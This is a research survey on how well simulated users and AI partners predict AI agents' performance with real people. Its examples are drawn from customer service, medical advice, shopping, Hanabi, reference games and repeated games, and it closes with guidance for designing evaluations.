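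To correct these habits, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. So making a simulator sound more like a customer in some respects can make it a worse predictor of how the agent will do.

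### When the score and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers often contradicted the program's reward. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also distributed nearly the same way whether the reward was 0 or 1.

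One reason is that the program accepts only one final state of the database. If a customer's script calls for a refund to a credit card but the participant happily accepts a gift card, the reward is zero. The tasks can also be flawed. *J-tau* reports that even after revisions, τ-bench contains some tasks that no agent can solve and others with more than one correct outcome.

The program can also be right when the customer is dissatisfied. Participants could report that the agent had failed because of a policy that it clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations where they did so had full reward. Some of the 33% may be correct refusals. A participant may also be satisfied when the agent has failed, since someone playing a customer may not notice that the agent has broken a rule or changed the wrong item.

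These disagreements limit what the comparison between 63.6% and 77.8% can show. It fairly compares how often the database matched the expected result, because the tasks, agent and rule were the same for real and simulated customers. But it doesn't show that real customers got what they wanted 14 percentage points less often. Yao and colleagues refined the scripts using simulated customers, and a simulator that follows its script closely will tend to lead the agent to the expected result, while a person may reach a different result that is just as good. Such cases could explain some of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

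Human judgments of the simulated conversations would help, but a language model's ratings can't replace them. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that the participants had also rated, it scored the agent higher than they did on human-likeness, by 55% of the scale. Its overall scores were also higher, by 18% of the scale, although it scored the agent slightly lower on task completion.

### Participants in four countries

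*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench's shop tasks to study people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.2.

They first tested whether the choice of simulator matters by having each of four models play the customer in all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of almost nine percentage points by changing only the simulator.

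To choose tasks for the trial with people, the researchers ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each group. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks. The instructions for both people and simulators left out names and personality descriptions.

The agent's success rate over the 18 tasks was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. The differences were larger at particular difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people.

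Some of the underestimation on hard tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them. If the agent would complete a task with the simulator one time in five, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row. The task then counts as one the agent never completes, and almost any new group of customers would appear to do better. When the researchers limited the simulator's politeness and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the moderate tasks, because their success rate would probably rise towards the overall average of about 68% in repeated runs. Still, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can make a large difference.

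The agent's success rate also differed widely between groups in the United States. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (p < .001, after adjusting for factors such as age, education and experience with AI). Its 50% success rate with simulated users was therefore close to its rate with the first group but more than ten points above its rate with the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the two groups' rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because race and dialect varied together, the study can't show how much of the difference is due to dialect.

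Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were not statistically significant.

Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with real users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. With real users, they blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated users, those figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's errors and might never learn how real customers misread instructions or leave out part of a request. No agent may be able to prevent some of those failures, but an agent that double-checked the details might prevent others.

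### Reconciling the two studies

Zhou and colleagues report that simulators make agents look better than they are, while Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. The results are compatible, because a simulator can underestimate success on hard tasks and still overestimate it on average. A measure that both studies use helps to compare them:

E = the sum over difficulty levels *i* of w_i · |human success rate at level *i* − simulated success rate at level *i*|,

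where w_i is the share of the data at that level. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall success rate but add up in E, so the difference between two overall rates can never be larger than E.

With GPT-4o as the simulator, E was 15.1 points for the American participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study and 9.6 points in Zhou and colleagues' study. GPT-4o's overall success rate in the latter study was therefore within 9.6 points of the human rate, so the 14-point gap must come from a different simulator. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o overstated the average by about five points. Both results are consistent with GPT-4o making a modest error on average.

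The remaining difference has several possible causes. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each level and used a weaker agent. Their simulated success rates come from only 15 conversations per level, so chance variation adds to E. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the average result across all their simulators, which makes the levels more stable. When they compared separate groups of people with each other, E was 8.1 points, so even a perfect simulator would not have scored zero.

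Against that baseline, some simulators look better than the headline result suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an E of 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, although it communicated much less like a person than most of the other simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score for resembling real users, but its E was 11.9 points. These results suggest that a simulator that communicates more like a person doesn't necessarily produce more accurate success rates.

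In both studies, participants acted out someone else's request, and a person who had lost their own money might persist longer or give up sooner. Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether simulators would rank several agents in the right order.

### Medical advice

In customer service, the agent makes the final change to the database, but in a medical conversation the person has to understand the advice and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied such medical conversations in a randomized trial of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. They collected the data in 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

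Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a sudden severe headache. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought were relevant. Three groups each consulted one of the models. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

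The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and had it answer the questions directly. In a third version, GPT-4o played a patient who consulted the model and then answered the same questions.

| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient, after consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
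| Member of the public, after consulting a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. They were less likely to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. A good score for the model alone, or even with a simulated patient, would therefore have overstated how much it helped the public.

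The transcripts show two places where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, well below their results when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people began with incomplete information, and nine of them never supplied the rest. People also left the relevant condition out of their answer in about half of the conversations where a model mentioned one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and only about a third were correct, so people had to choose among them without medical training.

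Simulated patients answered more accurately than people on average, and their answers varied less. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or none did. Repeating the simulation therefore added very little information about how different patients might fare.

The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios would cause difficulty. A line fitted through the simulated and human success rates would have a slope of 1 if the two rose together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and all close to zero or negative for relevant conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their ranges are well below 1.

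The participants were healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and leave more out. Newer models may also ask better questions. Neither possibility makes the old simulations more accurate, and a developer would need a new trial to learn whether simulated patients have improved along with the models.

### The case for simulators

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favorable account. It draws on 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi-3. The participants asked for help with a math problem or a piece of writing and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations.

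With only basic information about the user, the simulator wrote much longer messages than people. In math tutoring, its messages averaged 89.5 words when it reasoned before writing, while people's averaged 15.5. Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of the person it was imitating, which could include that person's knowledge, preferences, writing habits and way of responding to help. With the best profile for tutoring, its messages averaged 23.5 words.

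The profiles also brought the simulated ratings closer to the human ones. The researchers divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and either problem difficulty or document type, and compared average ratings. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings, which is 1 when the two orders match, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. When GPT-4o rated the human tutoring conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the participants' own, so 0.77 was close to the highest correlation the rating method allowed.

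A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a real person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for writing. A developer who wants to compare 50 versions of an assistant can't recruit a new group of people for each, but a simulator that ranks the versions roughly correctly can narrow them to a few worth testing with people.

These results don't contradict the 2026 studies. A correlation measures whether the simulator ranks assistants in the right order, so it stays the same if the simulator gives every assistant two extra points. Zhou and colleagues measured an agent's level of success, which those extra points would change a great deal.

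One weakness of the correlations is that Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the conversation that the simulator then tried to reproduce, which gave it information that a developer wouldn't have about future users. A simulator that does well with a mixed group of assistants may also still be unable to distinguish closely matched ones. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 models, 17 received an average rating between 8.82 and 9.10 for their conversations about writing. GPT-5 had 9.08 and GPT-4o mini 8.98, a difference too small to be much help in choosing between them. By contrast, when two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 41.9% of the time.

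Predicting what one person will do is harder still. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 40 people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus and built a "digital twin" of each, a language-model agent with that person's profile. The twins matched people's decisions to buy or not buy with an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 measures classification accuracy and has a maximum of 1). But only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart. The twins could therefore be useful for estimating how often shoppers buy something, but not for predicting which product a given person will choose.

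### Learning from real conversations

The obvious way to make simulators more realistic is to give them examples of real users. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, did this with 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant details. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it.

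They compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models:

- **Prompted.** The model had only written instructions, including advice to be brief and to quit if annoyed.
- **With examples.** At each turn, the model also saw the three human conversations most similar to the current one.
- **Fine-tuned.** The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash further on the human conversations, so that it learned to predict what the shopper would write next.

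In another test, the researchers gave the second and third simulators only conversations with the good assistant, then paired them with the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had, while the prompted simulator stayed unusually polite and patient. This matters because developers use simulators to test new assistants, whose faults won't appear in the old conversations. The test has so far covered only one kind of bad assistant, and a language model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. Its ratings of real shoppers correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports, as did the ratings of human observers.

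None of the three simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that looked only at words and word pairs reached 92%. This is a very strict standard, because flawless grammar makes a simulator easy to spot but may make no difference to whether the assistant finds the right shoes. In a post about the work on Google's research site, Meshi and Goldman (2026) note that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good assistant. They propose training assistants with these simulators and then measuring how well the assistants do with real users.

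Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, address the same issue by separating how human a simulator sounds from whether agents succeed and fail with it as they do with people. Their method, CUE, draws on a pool of about 170,000 conversations, mostly from customer support, and works as follows:

1. A language model compares what a real user wrote with what four simulators would have written at the same point. It turns the differences into instructions, such as how to phrase a request.
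2. One network learns to summarize a user's behavior in a conversation as a list of numbers, and another learns to turn those numbers back into instructions.
3. To imitate a past user, CUE summarizes that person's conversation. To invent a new one, it generates a new list of numbers that resembles those of real users.
4. The instructions, together with examples from similar conversations, go into the prompt of whichever language model will play the user.

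Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE against 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. CUE reproduced the agent's success rates and types of failure more faithfully than other methods that give a simulator a persona. The methods that sounded most human did not always best predict the agent's results, which fits the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' data.

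When CUE imitates a past user, it has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's replies. Its training discourages summaries that retain details of the task or its outcome, but the researchers acknowledge that some may remain. Inventing new users avoids this problem, but these users reflect the mix of conversations in the training data, whose users may differ from the people an assistant will serve.

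*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for programming tasks. The SWE-Together benchmark reconstructs developers' real sessions, and its simulator keeps each developer's original goal but adapts the feedback to what the new agent does. A fixed transcript can't adapt, so it may include complaints about mistakes that the old agent made and the new one didn't.

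## Records of how people and AI agents coordinate

Two teams can reach the same score in different ways. For example, two Hanabi pairs might both average 18 points. In the first pair, each player waits until the hints and visible cards prove that a card will fit. In the second, each player immediately plays any card their partner points to, trusting that it is playable. If one member of each pair is replaced by a newcomer who also uses hints to warn against discarding valuable cards, the cautious player can carry on much as before, but the trusting player starts losing lives. This problem could be predicted from a move-by-move record of the original games, but not from their scores, because the record shows which cards each player was willing to play and what they knew at the time.

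### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, use such records to measure how far two-player Hanabi teams depart from literal play. For each card played, they calculate how likely it was to fail, judging only by the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. They then compare this with what happened:

convention gap = average calculated failure probability − actual failure rate.

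In the worked example, hints have established that one of the player's cards is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 across the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player has no hints about their other cards, so the calculation only requires counting the copies they cannot see.

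| Possible card | Copies out of sight | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight copies would not fit, so the card has a 62.5% (5/8) chance of failing. If players took this risk 80 times and failed 50 times, the gap would be zero. If they failed only 10 times, it would be +50 percentage points.

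The gap can be zero if the shuffle is fair and your partner hints by picking one of your cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its color or its number. The hint rules out every arrangement of the hidden cards that doesn't match it but leaves the rest equally likely, because your partner would have been equally likely to give that hint in each. Counting copies therefore gives the true chance of failure, and over many games your cards fail as often as calculated. If you play only low-risk cards, the calculated probability and the failure rate fall together, so the gap stays at zero.

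When a partner prefers to hint at playable cards, a hinted card is more likely to be playable, so it fails less often than the count implies and the gap is positive. Fukushima and colleagues prove that if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record of the game, a long-run gap other than zero means that the partner's choices carried more than literal information. Such a gap doesn't prove that the two players shared a convention. In one simulation, a program that always played the card its partner had just hinted at reached a gap of +15.5 points with a partner that tended to hint at playable cards. Both followed fixed rules, and neither reasoned about the other's intentions.

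### Human, mixed and AI pairs

The human games in the study came from hanab.live, which also supplied the games for the Hanabi proxies. The mixed games came from a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played with three rule-based programs. For the AI pairs, Fukushima and colleagues simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based programs. The gaps below use unrounded figures.

| Who played the cards | Calculated failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
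|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Programs with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Human pairs took far greater literal risks than the AI pairs but still failed less often. In about 65% of their plays, the humans played a card that a single hint had pointed to. By the count, 41.1% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.5% did.

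Each time someone in a human pair played a card, the researchers also checked whether the card with the lowest calculated risk would have failed. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the cards people chose. People therefore had useful information that the risk calculation leaves out. Shared conventions are a likely source, but the records don't establish this, and the players could also have learned something from a chat or from how long their partner took to move.

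The result for AI pairs mainly reflects their caution. In 81.7% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so those plays added nothing to the gap, whatever the partner's hints meant. On the remaining plays, the gap was −3.5 points. Much of that came from a program called Flawed, which hints at random and will play a card that has only a 25% chance of fitting. Two other programs that took risks had gaps close to zero.

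When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed less often than expected with a human partner (22.3% of the time, against an expected 68.5%) and more often than expected with an AI partner (84.3%, against an expected 72.2%). Perhaps people read signals into the programs' hints that weren't there. But the website's players and the participants in the 2017 experiment were different people, probably with different levels of skill, and nobody recorded why they played those cards.

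### Three AI partners

The 2017 experiment randomly assigned one of the three programs to each game, so it supports firmer conclusions about the effect of the partner. The Outer program gives hints that tell the person something new. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular next action from the person. Full does the same, and also interprets the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

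| Partner | Calculated failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (points) | Hinted cards that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% |

People took similar literal risks with all three but failed about twice as often with Outer as with the others. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other programs' hints did, so a shortage of literal information doesn't explain the failures. The difference was in what a hint implied. When people played a card on their next move after a hint, it failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with Full or Intentional.

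Two participants supplied 53% of the human plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the differences between partners. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the gap depends on the pair and not only on the person. The programs differ in several rules, and finding out which are responsible would require an experiment that switches them off one at a time.

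People scored highest with Intentional, averaging 12.1 points under the strict rule, but had the largest gap with Full, so a larger gap doesn't mean a better partner. On its own plays, Full had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15.4% of the time. Intentional almost never failed, and its gap was zero because it almost never played an uncertain card.

### The effect of the scoring rule

The same games also show how much a comparison of human-AI and AI-AI teams can depend on whether a lost game scores zero (the strict rule) or not (the partial rule).

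| Team | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Under the strict rule, mixed teams of people and AI agents scored 3.5 points lower than the AI pairs (95% interval 1.7 to 5.5). Under the partial rule, the mixed teams scored 0.4 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strict rule lowered the mixed teams' scores much more because they lost their third life in 57.4% of games, compared with 26.0% for the AI pairs.

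The tie under the partial rule also depends on including Flawed. That program played in 1,300 of the 4,900 games and lost nearly all of them on a third mistake, and no AI game without it ended that way. The published averages therefore imply that the AI games without Flawed averaged about 14.5 points under either rule. The mixed teams scored about seven points less than that under the strict rule and more than two points less under the partial rule.

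Neither difference is a transfer gap, because none of the programs that played with people also played in the AI pairs. Fukushima and colleagues have a program named Outer in both sets of games, but the two are separate implementations.

### Large gaps without people

AI agents can also have a large convention gap. Fukushima and colleagues tested agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, in which each level reads more into its partner's moves than the one below. In self-play, the gap rose steadily from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5, where agents played cards with a calculated failure probability of 24.1% but failed only 2.4% of the time. An agent can therefore have a gap almost as large as people's when playing with a copy of itself, but this doesn't show whether it would understand a person. For agents meant to work with people, the researchers recommend measuring the gap in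 games with human partners.

A gap near zero can also be misleading. When a level-1 agent played from the first seat with a level-5 partner, the gap on the agent's own plays was +0.1 points. The gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to, but small positive gaps on hinted cards, which were far more common, canceled this out.

The human-AI evidence comes from programs written by 2017, but the study includes a small test of newer models. GPT-5.4 played 50 shortened games with a program modeled on Full, and 96% of the cards it played were certain to fit, compared with 42% in human pairs. When GPT-5.4-mini didn't reason before answering, it played 56 uncertain cards and 76.8% of them failed, close to the 71.9% calculated from literal content. GPT-5.4 hardly ever made the kind of play that gives human pairs their advantage, so its near-zero gap is weak evidence of how well it would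 read a person's hints. A different prompt might also have led it to play more uncertain cards.

### Conceptual pacts

Hanabi players can only name colors and numbers, but partners in conversation can invent shorthand. Two people who keep describing the same abstract figure might start with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end up with "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to refer to something, based on their earlier exchanges. The convention belongs to one pair, so a newcomer would have to learn it or negotiate another.

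Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for such pacts in 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents that could process both images and text. One agent described a tangram on a board of 20, and the other had to identify it. The researchers compared these games with recordings of 42 human pairs playing the same game.

The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and the human pairs in 99.8%. People needed about five turns to find the right figure at first, but soon needed only about two. The GPT-5 pairs took about two turns throughout, because they described each figure exhaustively, in messages about eight times as long as people's. By late in the session, the number of content words people used per round had fallen to about 30% of its starting level, while GPT-5's was still at about 90%.

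Partners can use the same words without having agreed on them, since any two descriptions of a green triangle are likely to contain "green" and "triangle". To separate agreement from coincidence, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching one speaker's words with those of someone from a different pair who was describing the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If shared history explains the overlap, the artificial pairs should have less of it. Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair.

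This is good evidence that most of the overlap came from the model's usual way of describing things. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 forms no pacts at all, because the measure was already at 98% and could hardly rise. The agents also had less opportunity than people to develop shorthand. A session ended as soon as an agent gave away a figure's label, so GPT-5 pairs mentioned each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The instructions also didn't reward brevity, and Vaduguru and colleagues' experiments with Gemma show that training with such a reward can make a speaker shorten its messages.

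### Replacing a copy with a person

Two copies of a model can do without pacts if long, literal descriptions work well enough. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person replaces one of the copies. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which came up five times, and they learned after every guess whether it was right. The model was again GPT-5, but it reasoned less before each answer.

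| Pair | Accuracy, first time through | Accuracy, fifth time through | Words per description, first to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | About 30 by the end |

By the fifth time through, the transfer gap was 29 points. Human error explains little of the gap, because people reached 93% when another person took GPT-5's place. GPT-5 therefore scored at least 23 points below what the best possible partner could have reached with these people, apart from sampling error.

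The transcripts offer some clues about the cause. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions said what a figure resembled, such as an ice skater, while only 5% of those in GPT-5 pairs relied on resemblance alone. Most of GPT-5's other descriptions listed shapes and angles, with or without a comparison. GPT-5 also reused its wording more after a success than after a failure when paired with a copy of itself, but it did not do so reliably with a human partner.

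Jones and colleagues then tested whether wordiness explained GPT-5's low accuracy with people. They told it to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in its games with people became as short as those between human pairs, but accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below the human level. Wordiness was therefore at most a small part of the problem. The researchers suspect that people and GPT-5 see different resemblances in the same figure, which would fit the results but has not been tested. They had refined the instructions by watching GPT-5 play with copies of itself, so a prompt developed with human partners might have worked better.

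Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found a similar problem with GPT-5.2. One partner described pictures of 12 baskets in order over four rounds, and the two could discuss each basket freely. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy started at about 90% and fell by about five points per round.

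These copies got worse with practice, while those in the tangram game improved. The games differed in several ways, including whether players were told after each guess if it was right. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and these mistakes account for part of the decline. The researchers had turned off its built-in reasoning but prompted it to reason step by step before each message or move. In a few extra games with built-in reasoning turned on, pairs of copies ended between 92% and 100%. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these conditions at most twice and without human partners, so it isn't known whether built-in reasoning would also have helped people working with GPT-5.2.

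### A puzzle that tests common ground

Besides agreeing on names for things, partners need common ground about the state of the task, meaning beliefs that they share and know they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from earlier research on human pairs. A Helper sees a pattern made of four tiles. A Worker has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern from the Helper's messages. All four puzzles use the same four tiles in different arrangements, so a pair that agrees on names for them can save effort later.

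Forty people each solved the puzzles with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker sent a message. These pairs exactly recreated significantly more patterns than the other pairs did (p < .001). The researchers controlled who received the pictures, so this is fairly direct evidence that seeing a partner's actions helps. But success didn't improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the pictures.

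Earlier studies of human pairs found that people talk more and check more when they can't see each other's work. But the pairs in this study used about as many words either way, and they asked for and offered fewer corrections when the Helper couldn't see the tiles. The logs contain some likely reasons. In one game without the pictures, a human Worker placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction instead of asking the person to describe what was there. In another game, a human Helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a tile after placing it, and had to repeat the correction when the same tile came up in the next puzzle.

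People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. As Worker, GPT-4.1 referred to tiles by identification numbers that only it could see at first. Some people picked these up from its messages and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". GPT-4.1 also kept using long descriptions after its human partner had switched to short ones. A shared vocabulary can therefore develop when only one partner adapts, and here the people who adapted also had to remember the numbers or look them up.

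Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking for clarification because the model didn't build on their questions. The logs are consistent with this, but people may also have become more confident or wanted to finish. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants. No human pairs played this version of the puzzle, so the comparison with human pairs relies on older studies, many of which used speech instead of typed messages. Newer models may ask better questions than GPT-4.1 did.

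### Predicting a partner without adapting

An agent may fail to adapt to its partner because it hasn't noticed what the partner is doing, or because it has noticed but hasn't acted on it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish these two failures in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4 and four other models from 2023 or earlier play ten-round games with one another, with simple programs and with people.

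In one of the games, traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes, a couple chooses between football and ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, which earns each player 85 points over ten rounds.

When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the two events, it kept choosing its own favorite, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. GPT-4 would have earned more by taking turns. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the names of the options, their order and the story around the game.

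The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it only watched the game. It could therefore recognize the pattern but didn't use it when choosing its own moves. Asking for a prediction may have prompted reasoning that would not otherwise have happened, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 made the same predictions during ordinary play.

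In the next version, GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before making its own, and it began to take turns from the fifth round. GPT-4 matched the alternating program in 80% of rounds as the first player but in only 30% as the second.

Finally, 195 people played with GPT-4, which was randomly assigned either to make a prediction before choosing or to choose as usual. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4 more often and scored more points when it predicted first (p < .001 for both). They were also more likely to think that their partner was human. Because of the random assignment, this is stronger evidence of causation than a record of finished games. But no version of GPT-4 reasoned for equally long about something else, so the benefit may have come from longer thinking in general rather than from thinking about the partner. The trial also included no human pairs, so it can't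 show how much of the lost coordination the predictions restored.

The same people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Predicting first made mutual cooperation slightly more common but had no clear effect on people's scores (p = .64). In games with programs, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal unless the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. Newer models may cooperate more. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites several recent studies in which language models cooperated considerably more often than people in games of this type.

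## Designing an evaluation that supports claims about people

Before choosing a test, a developer should write down the claim the result must support. A company whose warehouse robots interact only with each other can rely on self-play evaluation. A company whose assistant serves the public needs other tests, and the choice of tests depends on the claim it wants to make.

| Claim | Cheapest test that can support it |
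|---|---|
| The agent works with copies of itself | Self-play evaluation |
| It works with other models | Cross-play with models that its developers didn't use |
| This version is probably better for users than the last one | A stand-in that has ranked similar versions in the same order as people did |
| It works with a particular group of people | A trial with members of that group |
| It works as well as a human partner | The same trial, plus pairs of people |
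| People do better with it than without it | The same trial, plus people working alone |
| People still work well with it after a month | Repeated sessions with the same people |

### The order of tests

The cheap tests should come first, because they find faults that would waste participants' time.

1. **Self-play.** Run the agent with copies of itself, and alone if the task allows it, to check that it understands the rules. Read the failures before rejecting an agent for a low score, because it may do better with people, as untrained GPT-3.5 did in the negotiation game.
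2. **Cross-play.** Pair the agent with models that nobody used while building it. Once developers have fixed an agent's problems with one partner, a good score with that partner says little about the next one.
3. **A validated stand-in for people.** This can be a human proxy or a user simulator. Validating it means testing several agents with both the stand-in and real people, and checking that the scores agree or at least put the agents in the same order.
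4. **People.** Run a smaller trial that includes both easy and hard tasks.

The Hanabi proxies don't yet meet the standard in step 3 because nobody has tested them in direct play with people. But the limits Dizdarević and colleagues place on access to them are a good model for protecting a proxy from overuse.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor, in which developers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks from every domain and report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Checking a ranking requires testing at least two agents with people, ideally including one that did poorly in simulation. A developer who tests only the top-ranked agent will learn how well it works with people, but not whether a lower-ranked agent would have done better.

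If developers use simulated runs to sort tasks into easy and hard, they should compare the human scores with a new set of simulated runs. Otherwise, bad luck in the sorting runs can make the agent seem to do better with people than in simulation on the hard tasks. This may have happened in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

### Changing only the partner

The task, scoring rule, time limit and communication channel should stay the same at every step. The scoring rule alone can create or remove a difference, as it did between mixed teams and AI pairs in Hanabi.

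Two models can exchange 20 long messages in a few minutes, so a ten-minute time limit never affects them, but it might cut off a person who reads slowly. The developer should choose a limit that suits people and apply it to the models as well.

An evaluation can accidentally give people and simulated users different channels to the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, the chat window showed participants traces of the agent's reasoning and tool use, and some of them found its replies wordy as a result. A simulated customer in τ-bench receives only the agent's messages. The difference may not have changed the success rates much, but it could have affected how people rated the conversation.

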